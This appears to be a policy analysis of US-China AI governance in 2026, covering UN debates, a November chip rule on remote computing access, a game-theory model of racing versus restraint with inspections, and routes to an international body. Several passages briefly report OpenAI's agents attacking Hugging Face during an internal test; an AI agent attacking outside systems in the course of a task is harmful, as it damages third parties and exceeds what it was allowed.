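China's main documents on AI governance, from the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan, put the UN at the centre and give every country an equal right to develop AI. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He wanted governments to "attach equal importance to development and security", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

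CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that the Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power. China can also support UN governance with little fear that the UN will impose anything on it, because developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and China has a veto in the Security Council.

The equal right to develop AI would be a problem in any agreement that limits frontier models, because a freeze would preserve the American lead in computing power. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. No wording can satisfy both this aim and China's wish to catch up, so an agreement would have to limit something other than the size of each country's AI industry, such as the most dangerous uses of AI.

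### Europe and the middle powers

Many other governments want stronger international rules. France convened the Security Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

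They agree less about where to make the rules. A European diplomat told Reuters that the risk of algorithms starting a war falls "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" (*AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*, The Straits Times). But after an earlier Council debate, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found governments divided over whether the Council should have a role in governing AI, although many supported human control and respect for international law.

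Europe has gone furthest with binding law. The EU's AI law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. It also covers American and Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature. But the treaty largely exempts national security, and China has not signed it.

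Middle powers have limited influence because most depend on American chips or on American and Chinese models. A new American chip rule in November 2026 made this dependence more obvious.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. American law already restricted the sale of such chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent them in foreign data centres.

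According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

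Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

Beijing replied the next day. The commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures, but also asked for talks (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Both ministries said the rule broke an understanding between the two countries. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held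 off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials complained that China was sending fewer rare-earth magnets than it had promised.

The rule also came from the Treasury, which leads the AI Dialogue for Washington. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

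### Can chip controls make AI safer?

Supporters of the controls argue that if Chinese companies are a year behind, an American company can delay a dangerous model for several months without being overtaken. Controls may also keep the number of frontier developers small, which would make an eventual agreement easier to negotiate and check. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that the best protection against Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

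The argument about time depends on American companies using that time for safety. In September, Trump said he would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Bessent's evidence is also poor. He said any attack using AI comes from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known attack of 2026, on Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to help defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

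Opponents argue that export controls convince Beijing that safety is an excuse for holding China back. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that the controls upset China more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan.

The controls could also make future inspections harder. Investors expected the new rule to increase demand for Chinese chips, and shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. As China relies more on its own chips, the United States will know less about how many chips China has and will have less to offer in return for access for inspectors.

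The damage to trust has limits. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen, and in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls. Bessent calls AI competition and limits on military AI "two very different" matters. That separation may hold for summits and an incident channel, but it would not hold for inspections, because China would have to reveal where its chips are to the government that is trying to restrict them.

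The licences could become part of a bargain. Washington could let Chinese companies rent more computing power in a third country such as Singapore if they accepted safety tests there and reported serious incidents. Inspectors could then check the data centre without entering China. The new rule already requires suppliers to identify a data centre's customers, and companies that use the exemption for American customers in the five countries must report the type, number and destination of their chips every month. An international chip register would need much the same information.

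### Why each country might race anyway

A simple game shows why two governments that both fear a catastrophe might still race. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing. The illustrative scores below show how good each outcome is for each country if no catastrophe happens, with the American score first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
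| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose that if either country races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p* and gives each country −10. The United States has to consider two cases.

- If China restrains, American restraint is worth 3. Racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*. Restraint is better once *p* is greater than 1/14, or about 7%.
- If China races, American restraint is worth −10*p*. Racing is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. Racing is better by 1 − *p*, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is less than 1.

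The same is true for China. Above a 7% risk, joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable outcomes. At a 10% risk, joint restraint gives each country 3 and joint racing gives each −0.1. Yet a country that expects the other to race still does better by racing, because its restraint would not remove the danger. A scientific panel that persuaded both governments that the risk was 10% would make restraint possible but not guarantee it.

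Each government's better choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to show restraint. If that probability is *q* and the risk of catastrophe is *p*, restraint is the better choice when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(13*p*). At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a government would have to think its rival at least 69% likely to show restraint.

With verification, each government needs less confidence in the other. Suppose one country races in secret, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it early enough for the other to start racing too. If they do, both countries score 1, instead of 4 for the cheat and 0 for the victim. The risk of catastrophe stays the same, since one country was already racing.

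| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence needed without inspections | Confidence needed with a 50% chance of early detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough | 30% |
| 10% | 69% | 20% |
| 20% | 31% | 12% |

In this example, inspectors who miss half of all violations still make a large difference, because they reduce the reward for cheating and protect a country that keeps its word. This is a good reason to start with imperfect inspections. False accusations would weaken the effect, because a country could abandon its restraint over a violation that never happened.

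The results depend heavily on the scores. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", and a leader who believes this would give a much higher score to racing alone. If that score were 10 instead of 4, restraint would be the best response to restraint only above a 35% risk. Leaders may also disagree about the risk. In September Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. At a risk near zero, restraint without inspections is never the best response in this game.

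The model also leaves out several things that matter in practice. The two countries are not equal, so a pause would be worth more to the one that is ahead. They will face this choice many times, which makes restraint easier because each can respond to the other's earlier choices. Companies can race when their governments would prefer them to slow down. Racing might also produce better defences, as Bessent expects, in which case it would not always increase the danger. Governments can also choose partial restraint, such as delaying only models that fail a safety test, which requires them to give up less and is easier to agree on than a halt.

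### Appeals from the AI companies

In 2026, some of the strongest pressure for agreement came from the people who build frontier AI. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. According to Financial Express, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call.

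On 23 September Amodei and Altman briefed the Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Amodei asked governments for four things:

- a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- stronger systems for evaluation and verification;
- international reporting of serious safety incidents.

Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions about AI, and that rivals had cooperated on powerful technologies before. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

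A ban on biological weapons made with AI would add little by itself. The United States and China both belong to the 1972 convention, which already bans such weapons but has no inspectorate. Common tests and incident reports would change more, and the two governments could discuss both in their existing Dialogue. Kratsios told the Council that governments should share best practices and not set up "a global regulatory scheme". Voluntary common tests would not necessarily conflict with his position.

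The appeals continued after the Shenzhen summit. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

So far the appeals have had little visible effect on American foreign policy. Trump did change his tone on domestic rules in November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. He told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with the Democrats on safeguards. The election is a more likely reason for this change than the companies' appeals. It may also strain relations with China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter chip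 controls. The next Congress could therefore pass the incident-reporting law that an international channel needs, but also give Beijing new reasons for distrust.

### Four routes to a body

| Route | Who would probably join | What it could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral first | The United States and China | Mutual commitments, with each side free to suspend its own if the other cheats |
| Club of willing states | European countries, Britain and some other middle powers | Safety conditions for companies that sell AI in members' markets |
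| United Nations | Nearly every country, but probably not the United States | Very little, since both powers can veto Security Council sanctions |
| Linked national institutes | Government testers, perhaps with China's association | Nothing directly, though national regulators could act on shared results |

Only the bilateral route begins with the two governments that matter most, and it fits Trump's preference for dealing directly with Xi. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as an AI incident, or on tests a model must pass before release, other countries could join later. Those countries might resent rules they had no part in writing, but the greater danger is that the two powers stop at a vague statement.

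A club of countries could start without the United States or China. Companies that want customers in Europe already have to follow European law, so a group of countries with similar rules would have some power over American and Chinese developers. The US government would resist, since it has already warned the EU against further AI regulation. A club that relied on access to its market for leverage would also have trouble regulating models that companies keep for their own use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so conditions on sales might not have prevented the attack.

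The UN can give an agreement legitimacy and include the countries that mostly use AI developed elsewhere. But its members can't make the United States accept inspections, and China has shown no more willingness to accept them. The General Assembly would be more useful for endorsing an agreement that Washington and Beijing had already reached.

Linking the national institutes requires the least from governments. In June Trump signed an order calling on American companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models, so that officials could check for cybersecurity and national security risks. American testers could compare their methods with those of testers in Britain, Singapore and China without giving them access to the models. The obvious weakness is that Beijing would need to give the job to a body with engineers and access to unreleased models.

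The bilateral and institute routes work best together. The two governments could decide what they want to know, and the institutes could work out how to test it. A later agreement could then draw on trained staff and tested methods, though this arrangement would fall well short of an inspectorate.

### How soon could a treaty come?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and other specialists think an arms-control treaty on AI is very unlikely in the near future. Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told The Straits Times that it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. American law is another obstacle, because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all take part, and so would need votes from both parties.

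The strongest reply is that a crisis can quickly change what governments will accept. American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests. Their governments then argued about inspections for years without agreeing. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both in October 1962, and by August 1963 they had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on inspections for them.

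The precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing should do the technical work early and limit a first treaty to what they can check. But most work on a dangerous AI model is much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A crisis could also make the two countries more hostile, especially if each blamed the other's AI. Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, expects AI mistakes to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, a treaty might come quickly, but only after a catastrophe.
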